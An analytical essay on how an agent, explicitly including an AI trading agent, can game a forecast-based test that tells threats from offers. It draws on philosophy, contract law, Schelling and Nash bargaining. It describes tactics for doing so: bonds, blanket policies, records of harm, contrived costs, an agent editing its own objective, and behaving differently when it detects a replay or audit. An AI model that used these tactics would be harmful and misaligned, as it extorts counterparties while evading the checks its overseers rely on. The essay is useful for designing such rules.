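# Gaming a predicted-behavior test of coercion by committing to harm in advance

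## How does a predicted-behavior test tell a threat from an offer?

A predicted-behavior test of coercion distinguishes threats from offers by forecasting what the person or AI agent making a demand would have done without making one. The demand is a threat if refusing it would leave the other party worse off than in that forecast, and an offer otherwise. An agent can game the test by committing in advance to a harmful act. Any competent observer would then forecast the harm even without a demand. Refusing to pay the agent to hold off would leave the other party no worse off than forecast, so the test classifies the demand for payment as an offer.

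The test is part of a larger literature on coercion. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as controlling what a person does by force or threats. Physical coercion acts on the body, as when one person shoves another or locks him up. Volitional coercion works through the victim's own choice, as when a robber makes handing over the wallet the only way to stay alive. Bargaining raises questions about volitional coercion. Whether an act counts as coercion matters because consent given under coercion is invalid, and a person who damages property under coercion normally bears less blame. Many theorists hold that threats coerce and offers do not, though some think that a few offers do as well. A rule against coercion therefore needs a way to tell threats from offers other than by the wording of a demand.

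### The same words, robbery or sale

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the form of a conditional threat: P will bring about consequence C if and only if Q does A. An ordinary sale has the same form, since the seller will hand over the goods if and only if the buyer pays. A robber in an alley might say "Your money or your life," but the same words could also describe a drug company's terms for a medicine that keeps the customer alive. Any statement of this kind is a proposal: if you do this, I will do that; if not, I will do something else.

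*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes a bookseller who asks a steep price for a first edition of *On Liberty* from a buyer who cannot bear to live without it. The buyer did not have the book before the seller named the price, and if she refuses, she is exactly where she was. Describing the seller as demanding money and threatening to withhold the book is accurate but leaves this out. Her situation before the proposal is the baseline, the state of affairs against which one compares a proposal to see whether it makes the recipient worse or better off.

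Every proposal has two branches, one for compliance and one for refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the branch the recipient likes less with the baseline. For a robber's victim, that branch is "keep your valuables and I will hurt you". People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so this branch is worse than the baseline and the proposal is a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is "do not pay and you get no holiday". Nobody normally gets a holiday for free, so this branch is no worse than the baseline and the proposal is an offer. In bargaining, the recipient likes the refusal branch less, so a threat is a proposal whose refusal leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer is one whose refusal does not. The other branch does not affect the classification, so a proposal that combines a reward for compliance with a penalty for refusal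 (a "throffer") counts as a threat.

Some announcements of harm are warnings, which are neither threats nor offers. A warning is a truthful report of harm that the speaker would do even if announcing it could gain them nothing. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick, describes four employers who each say, before a union vote, that the plant will close if the union wins. The statement is a threat if the employer would rather stay in business and says it to swing the vote. It is also a threat if the employer does not care whether the plant closes but wants the union to lose. It is a warning if the employer would rather close than deal with a union and speaks only to inform. The fourth case, in which the employer would rather close but also hopes to sway the vote, is disputed. By the definition above it is still a warning, since the employer would close the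 plant after a union win even if the announcement could gain nothing. The handout compares this employer to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, hoping to make him work. That hope is why the teacher tells him, but it does not affect the mark.

The test predicts whether the plant would close if the employer had made no announcement. This works well in most of these cases, but less well when the employer is indifferent and equally likely to close the plant or keep it open, even though the motive behind the announcement is plain.

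### Two senses of "expected"

Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" introduced the idea of a baseline into the modern discussion. He described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and each of those adjectives can express either a prediction or a standard. A teacher may expect half the class to be late, as a prediction, and still expect everybody to be on time, as a standard. Kiener therefore separates a statistical baseline, the course of events that one would predict, from a moral baseline, the course that morality requires. The two coincide in the robber's case, because people generally do not get shot for keeping their money, and they should not.

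Nozick described a case in which the predictive and moral baselines give different results. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with anything the slave has done. One day he tells the slave that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now performs some service. On a purely predictive baseline, the slave would have been beaten anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off and complying spares him a beating. The owner has therefore made an offer. On a moral baseline, nobody would beat the slave or own him, so refusing leaves him worse off and the same proposal is a threat.

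Almost everyone who discusses the case thinks that the slave acts under coercion. Even Zimmerman, who argues for a morally neutral account in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), grants that there is something coercive about the proposal and tries to explain it by other means. Nozick let the slave's preference decide which baseline applies.

The predictive baseline sometimes identifies a threat where the moral baseline does not. Zimmerman also retells Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 and one day demands a disagreeable task as well. If morality requires the supplier to provide no drug at all, an addict who goes without it loses nothing he ought to have had. By the predictive baseline, he loses a dose he would otherwise have bought on the usual terms, so the new demand is a threat, and Nozick agreed that it was.

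The "predictive" baseline in the predicted-behavior test is what would have happened on this occasion without the proposal, and the agent's habits count only as evidence for it. This follows Frankfurt and Zimmerman. *Coercion* (2026), a handout from the same ethics course on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, reports his objection to Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, yet has only made a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed to subtract the proposer's intervention and look at what would have happened without it. Zimmerman makes a related point about the highwayman, arguing that what matters is how the victim would have fared without the proposal, regardless of any past dealings between them.

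### The test, step by step

With that settled, the procedure is short.

1. Delete the demand. Keep the world as it stood at the moment before the agent spoke, and suppose that the agent attaches no conditions to anything.
2. Forecast what the agent then does, given its aims, its costs and everything it has done so far.
3. Work out how the recipient fares under that forecast. This is the baseline.
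4. Work out how the recipient fares if it refuses the demand and the agent does what it said it would do.
5. Compare. If the recipient does worse after refusing than under the forecast, the demand is a threat; otherwise it is an offer.

When a baker raises the price of bread, one can apply Step 1 by deleting either the whole price or only the increase. If one deletes the whole price, the forecast is that the baker keeps his bread, so a customer who refuses loses nothing and the new price is an offer. If one deletes only the increase, the forecast may be a sale at the old price, in which case the same announcement is a threat. Under the wording above, the agent attaches no conditions to anything, so the whole price is deleted and the baker is making an offer. Nozick's drug supplier is then also making an offer, since a dealer who asks for nothing presumably hands over nothing. A rule-maker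 who disliked that result would have to add a special provision for parties who already trade with each other.

No such trouble arises between strangers. Suppose that agent A can lawfully buy up a part that workshop B needs, and leave the stock unused. A has no other dealings with B. Each month one of three things can happen:

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 0 | 100 |
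| A buys up the parts | −5 | 35 |
| B pays A 30 to refrain | 30 | 70 |

A now tells B that it will buy up the parts unless B pays it 30 a month. Without the demand, A would probably leave B alone, because buying the parts would cost A 5 and bring in nothing. B would then get 100, which is the baseline. If B refuses and A does as it said, B gets 35. The demand is therefore a threat, because refusal leaves B 65 below the baseline.

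B might give in because, if B believes A, paying is worth 70 to B and refusing 35. The payment moves money from B to A without creating any. Their joint total is 100 a month whether A stays away or B pays, but it falls to 30 if A carries out the threat.

In a variant of this case, A runs its own plant, which uses the same part, and would buy the whole stock whatever B said or did. The forecast for B is then 35, and a refusal also leaves B with 35, so a proposal to leave the parts on the market for 30 a month is an offer. A would make it only if the part were worth less than 30 a month to its own plant. The verdict seems right, because B is paying a competitor for something the competitor wants for its own use.

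Most forecasts are uncertain, but the comparison still works for them. Let p be the probability that A would buy up the parts without making any demand. B's baseline is the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, 100(1 − p) + 35p, or 100 − 65p. If A is sure to follow through after a refusal, refusing leaves B with 35, which is 65(1 − p) below the baseline. This shortfall is 65 if there is no chance of an unprompted purchase and 58.5 if the chance is one in ten. It reaches zero only at p = 1, so on the strict wording the demand is a threat unless the purchase is certain to happen anyway. A rule that ignored small shortfalls would stop counting the demand as a threat at some p below 1.

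Zimmerman holds that a threat coerces only if complying is better than refusing by at least some threshold amount. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" falls short of it. He admits that he has no clear view about a man who demands $199 and will otherwise throw ink on a $200 blazer. For B the difference is 35 a month (70 minus 35), and the predicted-behavior test doesn't determine whether that is enough.

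### Why write the rule this way

The parts example shows how a forecast helps a rule-maker. A's purchase would be lawful, and B has no obvious right to find a given part on the shelf, so a test based only on violations of rights might well allow the demand. Zimmerman cites a similar case from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor is threatening the college even though he owes it nothing. According to Kiener, some who define coercion in moral terms have had to add a clause for blackmail, because reporting a crime to the police wrongs nobody.

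A predicted-behavior test also doesn't require agreement about rights. Zimmerman, writing about whether low wages coerce workers, observed that if coercion were at bottom a moral notion, the parties would have to settle who had which rights before they could say whether anyone had been coerced, and by then nobody would care about the answer. The problem is worse for someone drafting a rule for AI agents that deal with strangers across many trades and legal systems. A forecast depends instead on facts about the agent, and an AI agent may be easier to forecast than a mafia boss. Its operator can in principle restore it to its state just before the demand, remove its means of making the demand, and run it forward a few hundred times, provided that the agent doesn't notice the difference and behave better because of it.

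Because a rule of this kind is neutral, it catches some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should catch. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is making a threat by this test, so a workable rule needs exceptions for justified threats, and those exceptions will bring back some judgments about rights. The slave case shows that the rule can also miss a threat. A rule-maker might accept that risk on the ground that commercial agents rarely have a history of beating the people they bargain with.

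That reply assumes that the agent's history is independent of the bargaining. The test forecasts from the moment of the demand and treats everything the agent did earlier as data, including its contracts and announced policies. In Nozick's story, the owner's record of beatings is the reason to predict another one. He had not planned to use that record as leverage, but the test would give the same result if he had started the beatings a month before the demand for that purpose.

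## How can an agent make harm its predictable default?

An agent makes harm its predictable default by giving itself an obligation or a reason to do the harm before it makes any demand. Agent A would not normally buy up the parts that workshop B needs, because doing so costs A 5 a month and brings in nothing. Suppose that on March 1 A signs a contract to buy the supplier's whole stock every month, with a penalty of 50 for any month it misses. Buying still costs A 5, but not buying now costs it 50, so A will buy. On April 1, A asks B for 30 a month to leave the parts on the market. Assume for now that the supplier will release A from the contract if B agrees to pay.

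| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| What A does if it makes no demand | Leaves B alone | Buys up the parts |
| B's baseline | 100 | 35 |
| B refuses to pay | 35 | 35 |
| B pays 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Result of the test | Threat | Offer |

The wording of the demand, the price and B's two options are the same in both columns. Either way, B pays 30 and keeps 70, which is 30 less than it had before A came along. But with the contract, the test compares that 70 with a baseline of 35, so B appears to have gained 35 from the deal.

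*Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of an online behavioral economics text, separates unconditional moves, which it calls commitments, from conditional ones, which are threats and promises. "Pay me or I will buy up the parts" is a threat. A has split it into a commitment ("I will buy up the parts") and a promise ("I will stop if you pay"). B still faces the same choice, but the test applies only to the promise, with the commitment treated as part of the background.

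A person can make harm the predictable default as easily as a software agent can. In a university handout on Nozick, an employer would rather stay in business but announces that he will close the plant if the union wins, hoping to deter workers from voting for it. If he only makes the announcement, it is a threat. But if he first signs a sale of the site that takes effect on a union win, that win will close the plant whether or not he announces it, so his announcement passes as a warning under the test.

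In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, an article on duress in American law, Elhauge (2016) finds the same gap in the economist Thomas Schelling's definition of a warning. Schelling counts a statement as a warning if the speaker would have found it in his interest to do the harm immediately before he spoke. Elhauge points out that this definition includes statements by people who made a commitment in order to give themselves that interest.

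### Why better prediction does not help

The forecast in the right-hand column is correct, because A will buy up the parts once it has signed. If A's operator replays it from March 31 with no way to write to B, A will buy the parts in every run.

Greater accuracy even helps A. A mediocre forecaster that put the chance of a purchase at 90 percent would still find a small shortfall, which the strict wording counts as a threat, while a perfect forecaster would find no shortfall and so no threat.

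Committing to harm in advance differs from bluffing. If A is bluffing, it tells B that it will buy up the parts but does not intend to. B may believe this, but a competent forecaster predicts that A would leave B alone, so it sets the baseline at 100 and classifies the demand as a threat. Elhauge warns against assuming that threats made only for gain are always bluffs, since people often carry them out.

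Faking evidence differs from real commitment because it deceives the forecaster. A might show the forecaster a forged contract or, as in Elhauge's example, overstate its costs and debts. An AI agent might buy up the parts only when it detects that it is in a replay. In each case the forecast is false, and an audit, a second source or a more realistic replay can correct it. Contract law already treats this kind of dishonesty as bad faith. An agent that has really committed itself can let anyone inspect its records, and would probably want to.

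Commenters on Armstrong's LessWrong post *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013) ran into this problem while looking for a definition of blackmail that an AI system could use. Richard Kennaway argued that the baseline is an objective fact, the state of things before the negotiation. A blackmailer takes that state away from his victim, while a shopkeeper only adds an option. Vladimir Nesov replied with the example of a landslide that is already heading for an uninsured house when the negotiation begins. Things are then getting worse for reasons unrelated to the negotiation, and he asked how such a landslide differs from an opponent's decision procedure. For a forecaster working on April 1, the two don't differ, because A's contract is as much a fact about the coming month as the weather is.

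A has to make the forecast true, which can be burdensome, as a dispute over American health policy shows. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled in *NFIB v. Sebelius* that Congress could not threaten to withdraw states' existing funds for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, to make them accept an expansion of it. Justice Ginsburg objected, in a passage that Lawyers, Guns and Money (2018) reproduces, that Congress could have repealed the old program and enacted a broader one, and that requiring it to do so would be a ritual. Remapping Debate's *Does Congress have to tear down before it can build up?* described how this would work. Congress would end all Medicaid funding at the close of fiscal year 2013 and create "Medicaid II", which included the expansion, from 2014. A state that turned down the new program would then lose nothing it could otherwise have counted on.

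Chief Justice Roberts answered, in a passage Elhauge quotes, that practical constraints would inhibit, and perhaps prevent, Congress from repealing the program. Elhauge agrees and adds that there was no sign that any significant group in Congress preferred no Medicaid to the old Medicaid. To change anyone's forecast, Congress would have had to pass the repeal and bear the political damage, rather than just say it was ready to repeal.

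### A public pledge

A gives up far less than Congress does, and it has several ways to bind itself. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, Slantchev (2014) lists three ways to make a commitment credible: limiting one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A public pledge can use any of them.

An announcement alone would not change the forecast much, since A could break its word and save 5 a month. A therefore announces that it will buy up the parts every month, and leaves a bond of 10 with an outsider who will give the money to charity if A misses a month. Leaving B alone now costs A 10, while buying the parts costs 5. Any bond above 5 makes buying the cheaper choice. The pledge costs A almost nothing, because A keeps the bond as long as it keeps its word, and it pays for the harm only in months when B doesn't pay.

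The pledge can also leave the harm to chance. A might commit to a monthly draw that triggers a purchase with probability 0.6, then offer to cancel the draw for 30. B's baseline is 61, the weighted average of 100 without the purchase and 35 with it. B also expects 61 after refusing, so the demand counts as an offer even though the harm is uncertain. B gains 9 on average by paying, and each refusal costs A only 3 on average. Paying 30 is worthwhile for B only if the probability of a purchase is above 30/65, or about 46 percent. The uncertainty makes A's strategy fail only if A exaggerates by telling B that a purchase is certain after a refusal.

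A pledge must be visible to work, which weakens it as a disguise for coercion. *Strategic moves and commitment* gives observability and irreversibility as the two conditions for an effective commitment. B and the forecaster must both know about the pledge, so there will be a dated text recording what A promised to do and probably to whom. Anyone who later investigates why A promised to spend 5 a month on parts it cannot use can start with that text.

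### A policy that names nobody

A can avoid naming B by adopting a general rule to buy, each month, the entire stock of any part that has a single supplier and costs less than a certain amount. B's part happens to qualify. A may have written the rule before it heard of B, and its letter offering B an exemption for 30 a month may be one of twenty identical letters.

Such a rule can change the forecast for an AI agent just by being in its operating instructions, provided that the agent follows them. A firm run by people needs another reason to keep to the rule when nobody is paying, and the other workshops can provide one. If A spares B without payment, nineteen others will expect the same treatment, and A stands to lose far more than the 5 it saves.

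A general rule costs A money because it also covers workshops that are too poor or too stubborn to pay, and A must buy up their parts too. If five of the twenty never pay, A spends 25 a month on harm that brings in nothing directly. A might also buy parts that matter to someone large enough to retaliate.

In exchange, A leaves much less revealing evidence. The rule reads like a purchasing policy, and A's files contain no threat against anyone. The remaining evidence is which parts the rule covers. A company that stockpiles parts because it fears shortages will choose parts it uses, so a rule that selects parts A has no use for and other people can't do without is harder to explain.

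### A record of harm

In Nozick's example, the forecast was based on the slave owner's record of beating the slave every morning, not on a pledge or policy. A can build a similar record by buying the parts for ten months without saying anything to B, and then asking for 30 in the eleventh.

Ten months of harm cost A 50. Two payments of 30 put it 10 ahead by the end of the first year, and it then collects 30 a month. Over two years it makes 370 (fourteen payments, less the 50). B gets 35 a month for ten months and 70 a month for fourteen, or 1,330 in all, compared with 2,400 if A had stayed away. B loses 650 in the first ten months, while A loses only 50. Building a record always involves actual harm, whereas a pledge or a policy may never lead to any if everyone pays.

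A forecaster that knows nothing about A except its record could estimate the chance of another harmful month with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula that adds one to the number of harmful months and divides by the total number of months plus two. After ten harmful months out of ten, the estimate is 11/12, or about 92 percent, and a refusal leaves B about 5.4 below its baseline, which a lenient rule might allow.

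A's record of harm can still support the prediction after B starts to pay and the harm stops. The test requires a prediction of what A does when it makes no demand, and months in which B was paying A to refrain are very little evidence of that. Suppose that A did harm in each of the ten months before B started to pay, B then pays for ten months, and A asks it to renew the arrangement. If the forecaster leaves out the paid months, the record is still ten out of ten. A forecaster that mistakenly counts them finds ten harmful months in twenty, puts the chance of a purchase at one half and sets B's baseline at 67.5, which makes the request for renewal a threat.

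A's success therefore doesn't weaken its record of past purchases as evidence of what it would do next, but later changes may. For example, the parts may become more expensive, or A's operator may replace the model that runs it. A can refresh the record by letting the arrangement lapse for one month a year and buying up the parts. It then makes 325 a year instead of 360.

A more serious problem for A is that past purchases support a forecast only if their cause is still present. If A bought the parts only to be paid later, its behavior depends on the prospect of a demand. Under the test, the forecaster has to suppose that A attaches no conditions to anything. If this applies only to the current month, A will still buy, to protect its reputation for later months. If it applies to all later months too, A has no reason to keep losing 5 a month, so a forecaster that understands its aims will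 predict that it stops, and the baseline returns to 100. In that case, the ten months of purchases were closer to faked evidence than to a commitment, and they would mislead only a forecaster that counted them without considering why A made them.

A can close this gap if the harm becomes part of its character. Elhauge describes a loan shark who finds it useful to be the kind of man who punishes people for not paying. He becomes that man, and then kills a defaulter in secret, even though this does nothing for his reputation. Something similar could happen to an AI agent if its operator regularly retrained it on its own trading logs. After enough months of buying up parts, it might keep buying them without any plan. The forecast of harm would then be true even if A could never make another demand.

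The trace is the harm itself: ten invoices for parts that A never used, followed by a letter to B. A need not put a purpose in writing, but the sequence is suspicious, and B has had ten months to notice that A was buying up the stock.

### New costs and debts

A can also rearrange its affairs so that doing harm is in its interest. Elhauge describes two ways to do this in a contract dispute. In one, a supplier that would normally perform its contract to avoid owing damages takes on so much debt that the customer could never collect them, so walking away becomes attractive. In the other, a supplier with a profitable contract raises its own costs, or neglects to prevent them from rising, until the contract loses money. Either supplier can then truthfully say that it will stop deliveries unless the customer pays more.

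Debt of this kind doesn't help A, because buying up the parts is lawful and A would owe no damages for it. A can instead change its costs. Suppose A rents a warehouse that costs it 10 for every month the building stands empty, and the parts would fill it. Leaving B alone now costs 10 and buying the parts costs 5. Or A could agree to supply one of B's competitors and earn 8 for every month in which B's output is down, so buying the parts brings in a profit of 3. Neither arrangement requires a pledge or a record. A forecaster looking at A's accounts will see that A will buy the parts because that is the better business decision.

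These arrangements are harder to recognize than the bond because they aren't tied to any promise to do harm, and companies ordinarily have leases and supply contracts. This case may differ from the one where A owns a plant that uses the part, in which a demand for payment seemed perfectly fair, only in A's reason for building the plant. The disadvantage for A is that the new costs remain after B pays. If the warehouse stays empty because B has bought A off, A collects 30 but still pays out 10.

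In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested defining blackmail for a world without precommitments, arguing that rational agents should not need them. Armstrong replied that other options can serve the same purpose. The warehouse is an example, because A has promised nothing and a ban on pledges would not affect it.

An agent can change its motives in the same way. Elhauge observes that people sometimes work themselves into a rage because an angry person is more likely to carry out a threat, and he regards such anger as contrived. An AI agent with access to its own settings could change its motives more easily, by adding to its objective a small bonus for every month in which it holds the whole stock of the part. This would take almost no effort, and the only trace may be one line in a configuration history.

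This problem has come up in contract law. Elhauge cites an American appeals court which held that a party's reason for changing a contract must lie outside its own control, and takes this to mean that nobody can create a valid excuse for breach by running up costs or debts. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Credible Coercion*, are otherwise willing to enforce agreements made under believable threats, but according to Elhauge they recommend an exception for parties who went out of their way to make a threat believable.

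### The exit problem

All of this assumes that A can stop when B pays. The textbook example of an irreversible commitment comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. *Strategic moves and commitment* describes a driver who removes his steering wheel, so that the other driver has to give way. This works because he wants the other driver to swerve and doesn't want to swerve himself. A, however, wants B to pay it to stop buying up the parts. If A's commitment really is irreversible, it will buy them up every month whatever B does, lose 5 each time and be unable to offer to stop in exchange for payment.

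A's commitment must therefore lapse when B pays. It must also resume when B stops, because otherwise B could pay 30 once and be free of A for good. The full March contract would commit A to buying up the parts in every month for which B has not paid A 30.

That sentence is already the demand. If A publishes it on March 1, a rule-maker can apply the test that day, before the contract has any effect. Without the contract, A would leave B alone and B would get 100, but under the contract B gets only 35 after refusing. The contract is therefore a threat, and the letter of April 1 only repeats it. A escapes this result only if the clause stays hidden, or if the rule-maker judges the letter while treating the contract as given.

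Even a clause that escapes the test is evidence of why A made the commitment. A company that signed the contract because it wanted the parts would have had no reason to provide for payments from B. The inference is not conclusive, since ordinary contracts often include release clauses and most owners will sell at some price. A could also make the clause vaguer, by giving the supplier a general power to release A for a fee, and reach a private understanding with the supplier about B's payments. The evidence of A's purpose would then be in the supplier's files.

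A can replace the exit clause with discretion only if something else holds it to its policy in months when nobody pays. The policy might let management make exceptions as it sees fit, but in an unpaid month management would prefer to save the 5 and leave B alone. If nothing prevents that, the forecast returns to 100 and A is no longer committed to the harm. The nineteen other workshops, watching for signs of softness, could hold A to the policy. A then needs no exit clause, but every exception in its ledger will follow a payment. Granting a few exceptions without payment would make the ledger look better, but it would also make the harm less predictable, which raises B's baseline.

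A habit or a change in costs works better. Suppose A has acquired a taste for buying up the parts, or a side contract that rewards it for doing so, worth h a month. Buying then gives A h − 5, so with no payment on offer, A buys whenever h is more than 5. When B offers 30, A prefers the money if h − 5 is less than 30, which means h is below 35. So when h is between 5 and 35, A does harm by default and stops for the money, without having to put this policy in writing. The slave owner was in this position, since he valued the service more than the beating.

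The same range applies to penalties. With the original penalty of 50, A could not accept B's 30 unless the supplier released it, because it would end up at −20, whereas buying the parts would cost it only 5. With a bond of 6, A would still buy by default, because buying costs 1 less than losing the bond. If B paid, A could take the 30, leave the parts alone, let the 6 go to charity and keep 24. A would lose a fifth of B's payment this way, but it would avoid putting an exit clause in writing.

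## When is an advance commitment to harm believed, and what does it earn?

B will pay A to leave the parts on the market only if it believes A would otherwise buy them. A demand alone gives B little reason to believe this. Once B has refused, buying the parts would cost A 5 and bring in nothing, so A would rather not buy them. B can work this out, so it refuses and keeps its 100.

Cold War strategists met the same difficulty with nuclear threats. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), discusses threats to do something that the threatener has no incentive to do, either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to commit himself to the act, because a successful threat gets him what he wants, and he suffers the consequences of the act only if the threat fails. Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary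 may depend on the power to bind oneself".

A's threat can work even if B isn't certain that A will follow through. If q is the probability that A buys the parts after a refusal, refusing costs B 65q on average, and B will pay anything up to that amount. With a bare demand, q is close to zero, so A has to find a way to raise it.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, modeled blackmail as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes most threats implausible. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat more believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, if necessary by actually being irrational.

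Some of these remedies would persuade B without affecting the predicted-behavior test. If A only pretends to be mad, B may be frightened, but B's baseline stays at 100 because A is bluffing. To get paid and also pass the test, A has to change what it will actually do, for example by putting up a forfeit such as the bond of 10.

### Commitments that hold

In Schelling's example of a forfeit, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. True claims are easier to prove than false ones, so he makes this one true by betting a third party $5,000 that he won't go higher. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him.

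The third party is the weak point, because the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel the bet and point out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and he will collect nothing. B could use the same tactic against A. Under the March contract, the supplier never collects the penalty of 50, because A always buys. If B pays the supplier 1 to waive the penalty, the supplier can sell the parts to B instead, and A, now free to choose, saves its 5 by leaving B alone. B has then paid 1 to escape a demand for 30.

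A therefore needs a third party that B cannot reach or cannot tempt. Schelling imagined firms that specialize in such contracts and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. He also suggested betting with so many people that approaching them all would cost too much.

Another method is to bargain through an agent. The principal can give the agent instructions it cannot change, then stay out of reach until the deadline has passed. Or the agent can have its own incentives. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company has its reputation in later accidents to protect. An operator who sends out an AI agent with a fixed purchasing policy, and doesn't answer letters about it, is using Schelling's method of fixed instructions.

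B also has to hear about the commitment in time. If A signs in March and B never finds out, A spends 5 a month and earns nothing. Schelling noted that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. He also suggested, as a perhaps impractical idea, a law confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that a ransom demand would reach nobody. Being out of reach protects B only before A commits, because after that the harm goes ahead if B doesn't know about the commitment.

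Even a commitment that B knows about can weaken after B refuses. The demand has then failed, and escaping the commitment would save A 5 and B 65. B will therefore look for loopholes in advance. Schelling advised attaching the threat to visible acts and leaving as little as possible to judgment, but this makes it harder for A to disguise its purpose. A purchasing policy that lets management make exceptions leaves less evidence of that purpose than a clause about B's payments, though it also gives B more reason to refuse and see what happens.

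Finally, B has to believe that paying will help. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise of no destruction if he complies. If A takes 30 on the first of the month and buys the parts anyway, B ends up with 5. The penalty in the March contract makes the harm believable, but unless the supplier releases A from that contract, it also keeps B from believing that A will hold off once paid.

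B could solve this by paying at the end of each month in which the parts stayed on the market. B might then fail to pay, but A would lose only one month's fee before it could resume buying. Schelling recommended dividing a bargain into small steps so that neither side has to trust the other with much at once.

### Harm in stages and harm by chance

A can divide the harm as well as the payment. Schelling described a government that threatens to end its foreign aid if the recipient misuses it. Ending the aid would hurt both sides so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and a few early cuts show that the rest will follow. Similarly, A could treat the month's stock as ten lots, each costing A 0.5 and B 6.5. B may doubt that A would lose 5 on all ten, but seeing A buy two, at a total cost of 1, gives B some evidence that A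 would buy the other eight.

A punishment can also start small and grow by itself. Schelling remarked that shutting off the utilities removes tenants more easily than threatening to evict them by force. The landlord acts once, and the tenants then decide how long they can hold out.

Harm that grows by itself also helps A pass the predicted-behavior test, because the test sets B's baseline from the situation just before the demand. Suppose A places a standing order for one lot every three days, with a fee of 4 for canceling it. After the third lot arrives, A writes to B and offers to cancel the rest for a payment. The remaining seven lots would cost A 3.5, less than the cancellation fee, so without a payment A would let the order run. B's baseline is therefore 35, the same as it gets by refusing, and the letter counts as an offer. The test doesn't count the three lots already bought against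 A.

A threat can also be too big to believe, and A can solve this by leaving it to chance whether the threat is carried out. Schelling argued that a threat is too big only when its size makes it less credible, since a threat that works is never carried out. Suppose A could buy ten months' supply at once, which would cost A 50 and B 650. B might well doubt that A would spend 50 just because B refused to pay it 30. A could instead commit to a monthly draw with a one in ten chance of making the big purchase. Each draw would cost A 5 and B 65 on average, the same as the ordinary monthly purchase.

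*The Strategy of Conflict* has a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". In A's version of such a threat, nine refusals out of ten harm nobody, so A can usually repeat the demand without being harmed. If B keeps refusing for ten months, though, there is a 65 percent chance that the draw will have triggered the harm by then.

A simplified test can miss a threat when the chance of harm is small, even if A has made no advance commitment. Suppose A agrees to the draw only after B refuses. A forecaster who compares average outcomes will correctly call this a threat. A forecaster who looks only at the most likely outcome will miss it, because they will predict that B gets 100 whether or not there is a demand, and also after a refusal.

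### How much B pays

If B believes that A will buy the parts unless they reach a deal, there is a wide range of prices that both would accept. B would pay up to 65. A would rather take any payment than lose 5, and would even give up the purchase without payment if the contract allowed it. Credibility alone doesn't determine where in this range the price will fall.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the parties can make threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model in two stages. First, each party independently chooses what it will do if bargaining fails. Those choices determine the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. The parties then settle on the agreement that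 maximizes the product of their gains over that point.

With A committed to buying, the disagreement point is −5 for A and 35 for B. If they agree, they have 100 to share. Let x be A's share:

$$\max_x \; (x + 5)(65 - x)$$

The first bracket is A's gain from a deal and the second is B's. The two gains always add up to 70, so their product is largest when each is 35. That happens at x = 30, so A gets 30 and B gets 70. A price of 20 or 40 would give a product of 1,125, compared with 1,225 at 30.

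Without the commitment, the disagreement point is 0 for A and 100 for B. They already have the full 100 between them, so no deal can make both better off, and Nash's solution leaves A with nothing. The commitment is worth 30 a month to A even though A never buys a part.

The same calculation works for other harms. If an act costs A an amount c and costs B an amount h, committing to it earns A

$$\frac{h - c}{2}$$

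For the parts, A earns (65 − 5)/2, or 30. Committing to harm B is profitable whenever B would lose more than A. The most destructive act is not necessarily the most profitable. If A could also buy up the substitutes, at a total cost of 15 to itself and 85 to B, it would earn 35. Wiping out all of B's income at a cost of 45 to itself would earn it only 27.5.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, showed that Nash's solution coincides with those of the game theorists Raiffa and Selten whenever the parties can pay each other. They also split each game into a cooperative part, in which the parties share the best total equally, and a competitive part, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the parts example, the cooperative part gives each side 50. The competitive part is half the difference between their disagreement payoffs, which is −20 for A if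 it is going to buy and −50 if it isn't. Adding the two parts gives A 30 or 0, as before. A is willing to lose 5 in the competitive part because B loses more.

Nash's model also allows B to choose a threat, but in the parts example B has nothing to threaten A with. The model assumes that a party will carry out its chosen threat if bargaining fails, which B had reason to doubt. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, acknowledge that enforcing threats is more of a problem in Nash's one-time game than in repeated bargaining with contracts. A's bond provides the commitment that the model assumes. If A will buy only with probability q, the disagreement point becomes −5q for A and 100 − 65q for B, and A earns 30q, or 18 a month at q = 0.6.

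### Leverage and label

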